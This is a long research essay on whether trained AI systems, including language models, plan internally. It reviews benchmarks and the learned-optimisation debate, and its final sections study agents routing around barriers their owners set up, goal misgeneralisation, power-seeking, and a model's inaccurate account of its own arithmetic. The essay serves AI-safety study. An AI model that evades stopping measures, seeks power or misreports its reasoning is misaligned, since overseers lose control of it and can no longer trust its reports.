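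*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by the AI model Claude Opus, attributes the models' failures to the design of the tests. Some versions of another puzzle, River Crossing, had no solution, so the models scored zero on them. For the Tower of Hanoi, a full list of moves for 15 disks would take about 330,000 tokens, five times the limit. Lawsen instead asked several models for a short program that prints the moves, and they nearly always got it right in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for a firm result.

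The River Crossing objection is clearly right for the versions it concerns. The length limit explains less, because by Lawsen's own estimate the models had room to list the moves for 12 disks, yet most failed before reaching nine. Lawsen thinks they cut their answers short, and quotes a model that did so in someone else's replication. But *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), another response, describes the original failures as broken rules, repeated positions and invalid sequences, which stopping early wouldn't cause.

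The short program also doesn't show that the models can plan. The standard solution to the Tower of Hanoi is in many programming textbooks, so a model can recall it, and it determines every move without comparing alternatives. The puzzle mostly tests whether a model can follow a long procedure without making a mistake. A model that makes one uncorrected mistake per 1,000 moves on average would finish the ten-disk puzzle only about 36% of the time.

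### Language models against classical planners

More recent models have done far better on harder problems. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, since updated with newer models, generated 360 new tasks in eight domains from an international planning competition. The block-stacking tasks had up to 477 blocks. The language models could write reasoning but couldn't use any tools, and each classical planner had 30 minutes per task:

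| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

These results overturn the earlier claim that language models can't produce long, valid plans. One of GPT-5's plans had 1,729 steps. Every model that had solved any tasks still solved fewer when the names were disguised, but Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only about 6% fewer. It also wrote much more reasoning on the disguised tasks, as one would expect if it had to work out what it could otherwise have inferred from familiar names.

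Corrêa and colleagues read this reasoning and found that the model often recognised four of the domains despite the disguise. It identified Sokoban, for example, from the way objects moved on a grid. Memory could have helped it in those four domains. But it never identified the other four, and the number of tasks it solved in them fell by just seven, from 141 to 134, the same drop as in the recognised domains.

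The model's methods are harder to classify. On block-stacking tasks, its reasoning often followed the well-known recipe of putting every block on the table and then building the goal from the bottom up. Chapman's Blockhead also avoided search by not trying to minimize moves, and Corrêa and colleagues accepted valid plans of any length. Gemini 3.1 Pro was furthest ahead of Scorpion Maidu in Childsnack and Spanner, two domains where plans repeat the same pattern of actions. In Sokoban, it solved 15 tasks to Scorpion Maidu's 22. Part of its score may therefore come from recalling recipes and carrying them out accurately. The classical planners ran on a single processor core, while the language models needed large clusters of graphics processors.

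### Some planning skills improve more than others

Huang, Zhang and colleagues asked whether planning is a single ability in language models in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026). They put 1,040 questions of eight kinds to open models with up to 27 billion parameters. Some were about single steps, such as which actions are possible now and what each would change. Others were about the whole problem, such as whether any sequence of actions could bring about a given situation, or which *landmarks* every successful plan must pass through. In the road network, B is a landmark on any trip from S to C.

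A statistical model with two separate abilities fitted the answers best:

P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are a model's abilities, b₁ and b₂ are the question's difficulties, and σ turns any number into a probability. Because the formula multiplies the two probabilities, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. If a model has an 88% chance on the first part of a question and 12% on the second, its overall chance is about 11%. Raising the first to 98% increases the overall chance only to about 12%.

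Larger models and models that wrote out their reasoning were better at questions about single steps but improved little on questions about the whole problem. Huang and colleagues also had the models keep four files, as a search program would, for unexplored states, visited states, dead ends and possible answers. This set-up worked in eight models, and in seven of them overall accuracy was no higher than with ordinary written reasoning. The models still had to decide what to put in the files, and they did this less reliably than a search program would.

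These models are much smaller than the ones that perform about as well as classical planners, and larger models may not have the same weakness. A system can also find a plan without being able to list every landmark. Still, the results suggest that a model might predict each next step well yet plan poorly because it represents what each action does but not what the whole set of actions makes possible.

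### What a score leaves open

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small, game-like environments whose rules and goals the player has to discover. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best model at the March launch scored 0.50%. In September, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with its standard *harness*, the program that connects a model to the environments. The model scored 99.9% the same day with a different harness that used OpenAI's features for managing context.

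The rise in six months is far too large to dismiss, and the model is unlikely to have succeeded by remembering solutions, since players must discover the rules of each environment. But the score doesn't show how the model chose its moves. It might have compared possible futures, or worked out the rules and then applied good heuristics. The difference between the two harnesses also shows that a score can depend heavily on the program around the model.

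Arithmetic is a simpler case in which correct answers don't show how the model reached them. Nikankin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked inside language models that could do simple sums and found many neurons that each applied a small heuristic, rather than one general procedure or a plain table of answers. One neuron might make answers between 150 and 180 more likely, for example, and another might do the same for answers that end in 5. The model's answer depends on the combined effect of many such neurons, which is usually enough to produce the right one.

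Claude 3.5 Haiku does something similar with 36 + 59. Some of its features estimate the sum as about 92, others determine that the last digit is 5, and together they produce 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, adding the ones and carrying the 1.

A collection of heuristics like this can handle sums that never appeared in training, so success on new problems doesn't prove that a model planned. Failure doesn't prove recall either, since a planner with a poor model of the rules also fails. Controlled changes to a problem are more informative than a single score. Disguising the names tests whether a model depends on familiar words. Similarly, forced detours revealed a weakness in the taxi network, even though its routes had been nearly perfect without them.

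### Training on successful reasoning

Developers train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning on problems with answers that a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. In outline, the training repeats three steps:

1. The model writes several attempts at a problem.
2. The program checks which attempts succeed.
3. Training makes the reasoning in successful attempts more likely and the reasoning in failed ones less likely.

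Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem in 5% of its attempts. If it tries 64 times and someone can check the answers, they will find at least one correct solution 96% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁴). After training, the model might succeed 60% of the time on the first attempt, because its weights now favour approaches it found earlier by trial and error. This is amortisation, as in the AlphaZero cycle, but the search is over whole attempts instead of moves on a board.

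After training of this kind, a model often writes more reasoning than before, so the training doesn't simply replace planning with a stored policy. The weights seem to store habits of reasoning, such as which approach to try first and when to check a result, and the model uses these habits to do more reasoning at decision time.

Researchers disagree about whether this gives a model new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. They often compare models by *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If every attempt has the same chance p of success:

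pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Shojaee and colleagues cite work by Yue and colleagues in which ordinary models caught up with reasoning models on this measure when both had enough attempts. That suggests the training mostly helped the model find, in fewer attempts, answers it could already reach. Shojaee and colleagues got a similar result on MATH-500, a set of math problems, when they gave both kinds of model the same number of tokens. But the reasoning models did better on the 2024 questions from AIME, an American math competition, and their lead was larger on the 2025 questions.

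The 2025 questions may have needed more reasoning, although people found them easier than the 2024 ones. Or the ordinary models may have seen some of the older questions in training, which would have hidden their weakness. On puzzles, which mostly avoid this problem, the reasoning models kept their advantage at medium difficulty even when the ordinary models could use the same number of tokens on extra attempts.

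Pass@k can also make an ordinary model look more capable than it is. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses have a 63% chance of including the right one. Random guessing could not produce a valid list of 100 puzzle moves in the same way.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as an ability. If training raises a model's success rate from one in a million to one in two, the model could already solve the problem in the sense that ten million attempts would almost certainly have included a solution, but for anyone using the model, the ability is new. Such a jump would also be hard to produce directly through training. With 64 attempts per problem and a success rate of one in a million, the model would get one success to learn from in about every 15,600 problems. It would probably have to learn from easier problems first. The harder question is whether steps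 learned there can combine into solutions that the original model would practically never have found.

GPT-4.1 solved 20 of the planning tasks, and GPT-5 solved 205. Corrêa and colleagues think training for reasoning probably caused the improvement. But the models may differ in other ways, and the comparison doesn't show how many more tasks GPT-4.1 would have solved in thousands of attempts.

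## Does training tend to produce planners?

The Sokoban agent learned to plan although nobody had built a search procedure into it, so training can produce planners. But we can't tell from one kind of agent how often this happens. Researchers have studied that question by asking what training favours in general and by proving what an agent must know to be good at many tasks.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) makes the best-known case for expecting planners. By its definition, a learned optimiser must search, using an objective it explicitly represents, so reliably achieving something isn't enough. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Hubinger and colleagues expected learned optimisers mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019.

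### Generalisation and compression

Hubinger and colleagues' *generalisation argument* starts from how much selection a good policy requires, which they call "optimisation power" and measure in bits. Each bit halves the remaining options, so picking one policy out of 1,024 takes 10 bits. Training can supply the bits by tuning heuristics in advance, or the trained system can supply them by searching when it faces a problem. The heuristics have to work for every problem the system might meet, while a search has to solve only the current one, so search becomes more attractive as the problems become more varied. Simple rules are enough for perfect play in tic-tac-toe, but the best programs for Go, chess and shogi used search.

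The *compression argument* is based on training's tendency to favour simple solutions. Suppose a network receives a map of a long maze and has to output a path through it. It could store every turn, but if the path passes 10,000 junctions with two exits each, and the turns follow no pattern, the list takes 10,000 bits. A general maze-solving program might take 4,000 bits, however long the maze is. If training favours short descriptions strongly enough, it might produce the general program even when the network has been trained on only one maze.

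But a short program doesn't have to be a planner. By following the rule "keep your right hand on the wall", you can get from the entrance to the exit of any maze whose inner walls all connect to the outer one, without comparing routes. Chapman's Blockhead was also compact and did no planning. The compression argument is therefore a reason to expect general procedures, but it supports expecting planners only where no reactive rule is as short.

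### A toy model

Hubinger and colleagues express the generalisation argument as a small model. An environment contains N kinds of problem, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training has P bits of optimisation power to spend, roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. The best amount of search is

x* = argmaxₓ [ (P − f(x)) / N + x ]

- x is the number of bits the trained system supplies by searching when it faces a problem.
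- f(x) is the number of bits that training must spend to build a system that can search this well.
- P − f(x) is what training has left for tuning heuristics. It must divide this among N kinds of problem, so each gets (P − f(x)) / N.
- The last x isn't divided by N, because the system can apply its whole search to whichever problem it faces.

Suppose P is 10,000 and f(x) is x². The best x is then N/2, up to a limit of 100, where building the search uses up all of the training:

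| Kinds of problem (N) | Best x | Bits from heuristics | Total bits per problem | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4,999.5 | 5,000.5 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 75 | 125 | 100 |
| 200 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50 |

With two kinds of problem, search adds almost nothing. With 200, it doubles the total, and training does best to spend everything on it.

The result depends on how many bits it takes to build search. Suppose even the weakest search needs 5,000 bits of machinery, so that f(x) = 5,000 + x². With 100 kinds of problem, a 50-bit search now gives a total of 75, less than the 100 from heuristics alone. With 200 kinds, search still gives more, about 71 compared with 50.

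Hubinger and colleagues say that the model relies on questionable assumptions. They admit that N is vague, because it depends on how finely one divides the environment into kinds of problem. They also assume that the amount of training needed to build a search doesn't depend on N.

### What if the problems have something in common?

The most doubtful assumption is that each kind of problem needs a completely distinct policy. A driver who has learned to stop at red lights in one town doesn't have to learn it again in the next. To allow for this, suppose a fraction s of the tuning helps with every problem and the rest helps with only one kind:

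total = (P − f(x)) × [ s + (1 − s) / N ] + x

If s is 0, this is the original model. With 200 kinds of problem and f(x) = x² again, raising s from 0 to 0.1 lowers the best x from 100 to about 5 and raises the total from 100 to about 1,047. Even with infinitely many kinds of problem, the best x is only 5 when s is 0.1. If just 1% of the tuning carries over, the best x can't exceed 50. Variety therefore favours search only when the problems have very little in common that a heuristic could use.

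For the taxi network, for example, a few shared rules were enough for most journeys, so it didn't need a separate policy for each of the roughly 21 million pairs of origin and destination on its map.

In some games, heuristics barely help. A *hash function* scrambles any text into a number that looks random. Suppose a player starts with a random string and, on each of ten turns, adds A or B to it and replaces the result with its hash. The player wins if the first bit of the final hash is 1. Nobody knows a shortcut for predicting which choices win, so a player relying on heuristics wins about half the time. A planner that can compute the hash can test sequences of choices before playing until it finds one that wins, which takes about two attempts on average.

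But a network would first have to learn the hash function, and a nearly correct version would be no better than guessing, so training would not reward partial progress. Hubinger and colleagues call this the problem of *reachability*. Training usually improves a network in small steps, so if a half-built planner doesn't help, training may never produce a complete one, even on a task that requires search.

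*Risks from Learned Optimization* argues that features of the training and the network affect whether the network learns to plan. A memory that lasts from one step to the next makes search easier to learn. A penalty on computing time discourages search, because it favours working out heuristics during training. A network that learns to predict people may also learn to plan, since people plan, and then use that ability for its own choices.

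### The objection from a fixed budget

Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, rejects the compression argument because a short program can still take a lot of compute to run. The usual measure of a program's complexity is the length of its shortest description, regardless of running time. Bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it is in order, is an extreme example. It is one of the shortest sorting programs, but it takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average to sort ten items.

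Human programmers like short programs because they are easy to write and check. Gradient descent instead adjusts the weights of a network whose size and number of steps the designers have already fixed. Vendrov imagines a network limited to 50 consecutive steps, with 100 million multiplications and additions per step and 100 kilobytes for intermediate results. Any computation this network uses to compare candidates is unavailable for running better heuristics. Vendrov thinks gradient descent favours short descriptions too weakly, if at all, to make up for this loss, so it may well produce a loose collection of heuristics.

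Vendrov allows for some exceptions. Randomly generated mazes may have so few patterns to exploit that search is efficient compared with the alternatives. Evolution may also favour compact procedures more than gradient descent does, because a genome can carry only limited information about how to build a brain. The objection also applies only to search, so training could still produce a control process in Demski's sense, which steers towards a target without comparing alternatives.

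### General-purpose search

In *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, John Wentworth (2022) replied that search takes much less computation when it doesn't list whole plans and throw out the bad ones. People rarely plan a trip to the supermarket that way. Someone who has little free time but many shops nearby first finds a gap in the calendar, then picks whichever shop is convenient at that time. This rules out a huge number of plans without examining them. Wentworth defines *general-purpose search* as a process that takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan for it.

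Such a search is fast only with heuristics, and heuristics are usually specialised. Wentworth answers that there are general ways to produce them. One is *relaxation*, which means ignoring some of the constraints, solving the easier problem and using its solution to guide the search for a solution to the original one. In a maze, for example, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance to the exit, which helps the agent choose which corridors to try first. Heuristics also tend to depend more on the environment than on the goal. Straight-line distance helps with road trips to almost anywhere, so an agent doesn't need a new heuristic for every destination.

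Search can also break a problem into smaller ones of the same kind. To get from Los Angeles to Seattle, a planner can look for a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento and another from Sacramento to Seattle. A single compact procedure can handle all the subproblems if it is *retargetable*, meaning that it accepts different starting points and goals as inputs. Wentworth therefore expects training to favour a retargetable search over one with a fixed goal.

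Vendrov partly agreed in a comment under Wentworth's essay. Vendrov thought the existence of general methods for producing heuristics was a strong reason to expect something like A*, a standard route-finding algorithm that uses heuristics, even though search takes a lot of computation. But Vendrov accepted the argument about subproblems only for recurrent networks, which can run the same layers repeatedly, and not for transformers.

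*Searching for Search* (2022), an essay written at Conjecture, points out that a transformer can't run a layer again on its own output within a single pass. If a search has to evaluate positions at three successive stages, the network must learn the evaluation three times, in three sets of weights. The search then loses much of the advantage of having a shorter description than a stored policy. This limit matters less for a language model that writes out its reasoning, because it can apply the same procedure many times.

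### Where the disagreement is about words

Vendrov and Wentworth use "search" differently. Vendrov considers a process more search-like the more candidates it evaluates before choosing. Human problem-solving may evaluate only a few dozen possibilities and relies heavily on abstraction and analogy, so Vendrov describes it as "not very search-like", while Wentworth considers it a central example of search. They can agree about how a person plans the supermarket trip and still disagree about whether to call it search.

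Wentworth's definition may be too broad. Another commenter, Oliver Sourbut, pointed out that it seems to include inverting a matrix, which calculates the answer to certain problems directly. The definition that Bush and colleagues use excludes matrix inversion but includes the supermarket trip if the shopper predicts where a course of action leads.

They also disagree about what training favours. Wentworth argues that training is more likely to find a policy that needs fewer weights to have particular values, because more networks implement it. Suppose a network has ten on/off weights. A policy that fixes three of them leaves seven free, so 2⁷ = 128 networks implement it. A policy that fixes eight leaves two free, so only 2² = 4 networks do. A network chosen at random is therefore 32 times as likely to implement the first policy as the second.

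Vendrov replied that gradient descent favours small weights, at least when developers penalise large ones, and that small weights aren't the same as a short description. Vendrov also argued that if most weights were free to vary, developers should be able to shrink a model like GPT-3 to a tenth or a hundredth of its size, but in 2022 Vendrov put the practical limit at about half before performance fell dramatically. Lucius Bushnaq answered that being able to remove half the weights already shows a lot of freedom, and that the remaining freedom might lie in combinations of weights, so developers couldn't use it to delete individual ones. Bushnaq also had some mathematical hints that small weights and short descriptions might be nearly equivalent, and Vendrov said that demonstrating this would settle their disagreement.

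Even if Wentworth is right about short descriptions, a network can't run a search that needs more computation than it has available. Vendrov's objection therefore holds against the compression argument taken alone, but is weaker when heuristics reduce the computation the search needs.

### Must a capable agent have a world model?

A planner needs to predict the results of its actions, so evidence that capable agents must have world models might seem to be evidence that they plan. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a theorem of this kind. It makes four main assumptions:

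- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, its rules stay the same, and every state can be reached from every other.
- The agent sees the state fully and doesn't choose at random.
- Its goals are sequences of up to n subgoals, such as "reach the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher", or a choice between several such sequences. The number n is the *depth*.
- For every goal up to that depth, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. The number δ is its *failure rate*.

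Let P be the probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. The agent's choices are then enough to calculate an estimate P̂ with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

If P is 0.5 and the failure rate is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.075 at depth 101 and 0.0075 at depth 10,001. Even an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 reveals P to within about 0.07 if it keeps that rate up to depth 1,001.

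The proof offers the agent choices between goals. Suppose a robot's push opens a sticky door 70% of the time. A researcher gives the robot a goal it can achieve in two ways: press a left button and then open the door at most r times in ten pushes, or press a right button and then open it more than r times. If r is 6, the left option succeeds only 35% of the time, so a perfect robot presses the right button. If r is 7, the left option succeeds 62% of the time, so the robot presses the left button. From this switch, the researcher can infer that a push works between about 65% and 74% of the time, and more pushes would narrow the range. An imperfect robot may switch at a slightly different r, which makes the estimate less accurate.

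The bound gives no information at depth one, where n − 1 is zero. Richens and colleagues proved separately that no method could do better at this depth, because when every goal has to be achieved with the next action, even a perfect agent's choices place no limits on any individual probability. To open the door at once, the robot only needs to know that pushing works more often than pulling. It would make the same choice whether the chances were 70% and 20% or 9% and 3%.

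The theorem requires competence at a whole set of goals, and real agents may lack that competence. Richens and colleagues therefore tested agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, but the models recovered from them still had a low average error, which fell as the agents became able to handle deeper goals.

### Containing a model without planning

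Richens and colleagues say the theorem proves that a policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. In the road network, for example, whenever an entry in the 20-entry table sends the traveller straight to the destination, there must be a road between the two towns, and these entries reveal all five roads. The table therefore contains the map, though not the costs. A traveller who follows the table still only looks up one entry at a time, rather than planning a route.

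In *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026), Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, including Richens, recovered world models from stored values instead. Values for a single goal may not be enough. If the traveller counts roads instead of costs, A and B are both one road from G, so the values for reaching G can't show which of them an action at S leads to. The values for reaching C can show this, because B is one road from C and A is three.

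Their method, *P-learning*, starts with a guess about where each action leads and adjusts it until the agent's stored value for each action matches the reward and later value predicted from that guess. They tested it on Reacher, a simulated robot arm, with an agent trained on only four goals, all of them positions. New policies trained entirely inside the recovered model were nearly optimal at goals the original agent had never trained on, such as reaching a particular speed of rotation.

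The original agent's values therefore contained information that its own policy had not used. To use it, the researchers had to do the background planning themselves, by extracting the model and training new policies with it. A capable agent may contain much of what a planner would need without being one.

### How far does the theorem reach?

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, provided their failure rate is below one half, and to environments that the agent can't fully observe. Cifuentes also showed that a much smaller set of goals, each a choice between two sequences, is enough for agents that don't choose at random.

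Cifuentes also noticed that the goals in the proof require very little planning. Because they have no deadline, the robot can wander at random until it reaches the door and happens to push it, and can repeat this as many times as necessary. Its only important decision is which button to press first. Cifuentes suggests that the theorem might be false if the agent also had to be quick. The goals are close to bets on how often an action works, so it isn't surprising that good answers reveal the probability. Real tasks have deadlines, and doing them well may require much less accurate knowledge of most transitions.

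Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, question whether one failure rate can describe an agent at every depth. They consider imperfect agents that choose actions using only the goal and the current state. They prove that, for any failure rate below 1, such an agent exceeds that rate on some sufficiently deep goal. Small weaknesses can multiply, so an agent whose chance at each subgoal is 99% of the best possible has only 37% of the best possible chance of completing 100 subgoals, and 0.004% for 1,000. This result doesn't contradict the theorem, which fixes a maximum depth, but it makes the assumption of uniform competence less plausible for very deep goals.

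Lu and colleagues therefore test one transition at a time, using goals whose best chance of success depends only on that transition. For failure rates below one half, their bound is

|P̂ − P| ≤ 1 / [2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)] + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

With P = 0.5, δ = 0.05 and n = 50, the error is at most about 0.025, compared with 0.104 from the original bound. An agent could then have an accurate model of an important step, such as logging in to a website, and a poor model of steps it never needs. But the algorithm that certifies a transition takes the true probability as an input and checks the agent against it, so it can only confirm an agent's knowledge of transitions that someone has already measured.

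### What training has produced so far

The Sokoban agent fits the generalisation argument well. It trained on randomly generated puzzles, where remembered routes are useless, and its recurrent network could apply the same steps repeatedly. Vendrov's exception for random mazes also covers it. It is weaker evidence for compression, because its designers had already made the network apply the same weights to every square. It also lacks the clearly separate objective that Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires. Its procedure has the rules of Sokoban built in, so it isn't a general-purpose search in Wentworth's sense.

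The way language models do arithmetic counts against the compression argument. Adding digits from right to left and carrying is a short procedure that is always correct, but the models that Nikankin and colleagues examined used many overlapping heuristics instead. The taxi network counts against a simple version of the generalisation argument, because training on millions of different journeys didn't lead it to compare routes.

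Leela's chess network is a mixed case. It looks a few moves ahead in some positions, but heuristics can outweigh the result of that lookahead. One might expect roughly this if the network has room for only a little search, though it also learned from the results of a much larger search.

Failing to find search inside a network is weaker evidence than finding it. *Searching for Search* points out that a network might search through constraints, such as the threats a chess player must answer, and never represent complete candidate plans. A probe that looks only for future moves would miss this kind of search.

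Evidence from language models suggests that planning depends heavily on how much computation a model can do before it answers. Within a single forward pass, the evidence for planning is mostly about an upcoming word or rhyme, but models with room to write out their reasoning can produce long, valid plans. Training can also favour longer reasoning when there is room for it, though some of that reasoning follows familiar procedures instead of comparing alternatives.

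On this evidence, training is most likely to produce a planner when problems share few useful shortcuts, the network can reuse its steps, and partial versions of the search already earn reward. A general preference for short programs explains less than these conditions do. Nobody yet knows how common learned planners are, because researchers have mostly looked for them in puzzles, games and rhymes, where they already had reason to expect planning.

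## What does the difference mean for predicting and correcting an agent?

People who use an agent need to predict what it will do in untested situations and correct it when it does the wrong thing. How they can do this depends partly on whether the agent plans at decision time.

### Stopping a traveller

Suppose somebody wants to keep the traveller on the road network away from G. Closing the road A–G stops a traveller who follows the stored table, but a planner who learns of the closure goes through B, so stopping the planner also requires closing B–G. On a larger map, somebody would have to close every route to G, including ones they hadn't thought of.

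The ability to find a new route makes a planner useful when a tree falls across the road, but it also makes the planner hard to stop when its owner puts up a barrier. Even without a goal of resisting being stopped, the planner searches for the best open route, so it will go around both obstacles unless its goal or its model treats the barrier differently from the tree.

An agent can get around an obstacle without planning. A thermostat keeps the heating on for longer when someone opens a window, and a walker who keeps one hand on the right-hand wall of a maze gets around most dead ends. Rules like these work only when they suit the obstacle. Testing an agent on many kinds of obstacle is more informative, because a stored rule will probably fail at some that are no harder for a planner than the rest.

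### The right skills and the wrong goal

An agent can also cope well with a new situation while pursuing the wrong goal. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to find its way through mazes and gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door. All the doors in training are red, so two different goals earn exactly the same reward:

- reach a door
- reach something red

Now suppose the agent enters mazes that each contain a blue door and red objects that aren't doors. It might go to the blue door, or it might find its way just as skilfully to a red object. In the second case, its skill has carried over to the new mazes but the intended goal hasn't.

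More training in the same mazes can't fix this, because both goals lead to the same behavior there. A few exceptions may not help much either. If one training maze in 1,000 had a blue door, an agent that looked for red things would lose at most 0.1% of its reward, leaving little error for training to correct.

Researchers call this fault *goal misgeneralisation* and have produced it in real agents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an agent that learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the reward was correct, since the agent received it only for collecting the coin. The agent failed because the coin had always been at the end of the level.

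Hubinger and colleagues use the red door to explain a risk from learned optimisers, but a stored policy can have the same fault. With the rule "run right and jump over whatever is in the way", the coin agent would reach the end of the level without comparing any routes. The definition of goal misgeneralisation in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) applies regardless of how an agent chooses its actions. It requires only that, in new situations, the agent does well by the standard of some other goal but very badly by the standard of the intended one.

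Experimenters still have to rule out incompetence. To do this, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) also scores agents on a goal they seem to have learned but were not trained on. In one game, a mouse collects keys to open chests. The test levels have at most three chests within reach, so a mouse that carries more than three keys is probably collecting keys for their own sake. Agents that did badly on the intended goal tended to do well on the substitute goal, so they had kept their skills.

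An agent that plans can keep pursuing a wrong goal where an agent following a learned rule would get stuck. Hubinger and colleagues expect a learned optimiser to keep pursuing its own objective in unfamiliar situations, because it works out its actions from that objective. If someone locks the red object in a box, a planner with a good enough model can look for the key, while an agent with only a rule for walking towards red things stops at the box. But Hubinger and colleagues also say it is unclear whether a system needs search to have a coherent objective, or whether search is enough to give it one.

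### A maze network with two destinations

A network may not have a single goal. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network with 3.5 million weights that had learned to reach a piece of cheese in randomly generated mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right part of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese, sometimes to the top-right corner, and in some mazes to neither.

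Mini and colleagues tried to predict which route the network would take in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate at some square. Always predicting "cheese" was right 71.4% of the time. A statistical model that used three distances, such as the distance from that square to the cheese, was right 82.4% of the time, so these distances partly predict the network's choices.

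The straight-line distance to the cheese was one of the distances that mattered, even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps needed to reach it. A planner trying to save steps would not need this distance once it knew the length of the route. The network seems to head for cheese that is close on the screen, even when walls make the route long, which looks more like a heuristic than a comparison of routes.

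### Which kind of agent is easier to predict?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote a report on whether AI systems might seek power and endanger humanity. In a discussion under *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, the reviewer Ben Garfinkel pointed out that AlphaGo can use extra time to choose a better move only with its tree search. He thought this difference might matter for safety.

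One reason is that a test may not reveal what a planner will do when it can search for longer. In an earlier example, a search first tried a neglected move after about 580 simulations. A tester who allowed 500 simulations per move would never see the program play that move, but it might do so when a user allowed 5,000. Carlsmith connects this with AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's worry that people could turn up a system's intelligence just by letting its loops run longer. A planner can also take actions that never occurred in training, because it only has to predict that they will work.

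Carlsmith agreed that a dial like this would be worrying, but thought the worry had little to do with how planning is defined. A planner hidden in an opaque network may have no dial that anyone can find. Garfinkel's stricter kind of planner, which gets better at a problem by thinking about it, could change its behaviour without any new data. Carlsmith thought this made it more dangerous, but counted the danger as a risk of continued learning.

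Carlsmith was more concerned about agents that simulate the results of their actions than about agents that don't, because the simulations might show that gaining power would help the agent reach its goal. Better simulations in a new model could show this even if no earlier model's simulations had. Training could also produce heuristics that favour gaining power even in an agent that doesn't plan, but Carlsmith thought this less likely. The argument assumes that gaining power would serve the agent's goal, and some philosophers think nobody has shown this for a wide enough range of goals.

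Vendrov suggests almost the opposite in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*. People mainly need to predict how a system will go wrong in new situations, and a short, readable program can be very hard to predict. One of Vendrov's examples is the *3n + 1* procedure, which halves a whole number if it is even, triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. Starting from 26 takes 10 steps, but starting from 27 takes 111 and goes as high as 9,232. A large bundle of heuristics is harder to read, but its failures in new situations may be easier to predict.

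Vendrov also suspects that search is more likely to fail catastrophically than a control process of the same ability, especially if the search pursues a simple, brittle objective. Human programmers tend to write such searches, and an AI tool that writes programs may copy them. Vendrov therefore speculates that an agent trained end to end could be safer than such a tool, but adds that both search and control could be deadly in a capable enough system. Vendrov is unsure about AlphaZero's policy network, because a network that learned to imitate a search might fail in similar ways.

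The taxi network is evidence against the idea that heuristics fail gradually, since its near-perfect record didn't show how badly it would handle a few forced detours. But when it failed, it didn't find a valid route to the destination. A good planner given the wrong destination would have successfully reached it, which is worse in many settings.

Garfinkel and Vendrov also seem to have different predictions in mind. An amateur can't predict AlphaZero's next move but can safely predict that AlphaZero will win, because its goal is known and its model of the game is correct. Anyone can read the traveller's next move from the table, but not where the traveller will end up if a road has closed. A planner's results are therefore easier to predict than its actions, but only for someone who knows its goal. The red-door agent shows how hard it can be to learn an agent's goal from its behaviour.

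### Retargeting the search

If people can find a planner's goal, they may be able to correct the planner by changing it. To send the planner at S to C instead of G, they only have to change the name of the destination. To redirect the traveller with the table, they have to rewrite the entries for both S and B. Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) proposes making the first kind of change inside a trained network:

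1. Find the network's internal concept of a suitable goal, such as what the user intends.
2. Find its internal search process.
3. Change the input to the search so that it pursues this concept.

The proposal assumes that the network has such a concept and that training has given it the general-purpose search described in the previous section. If both assumptions hold, the proposal would solve what Hubinger and colleagues call the *inner alignment problem*, which is the gap between the objective that developers train a system on and the one it learns. It wouldn't help developers choose the right objective. Wentworth doesn't consider the method reliable enough to try on a superintelligent system, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. Developers would probably have to keep resetting the goal during training, starting before the search had fully formed.

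Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, doubted in the comments that the systems people care about would work this way. A system that can do 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, or even a million, and then most of the work is choosing which plans to consider. Changing the goal the system uses to compare plans may not change how it chooses them.

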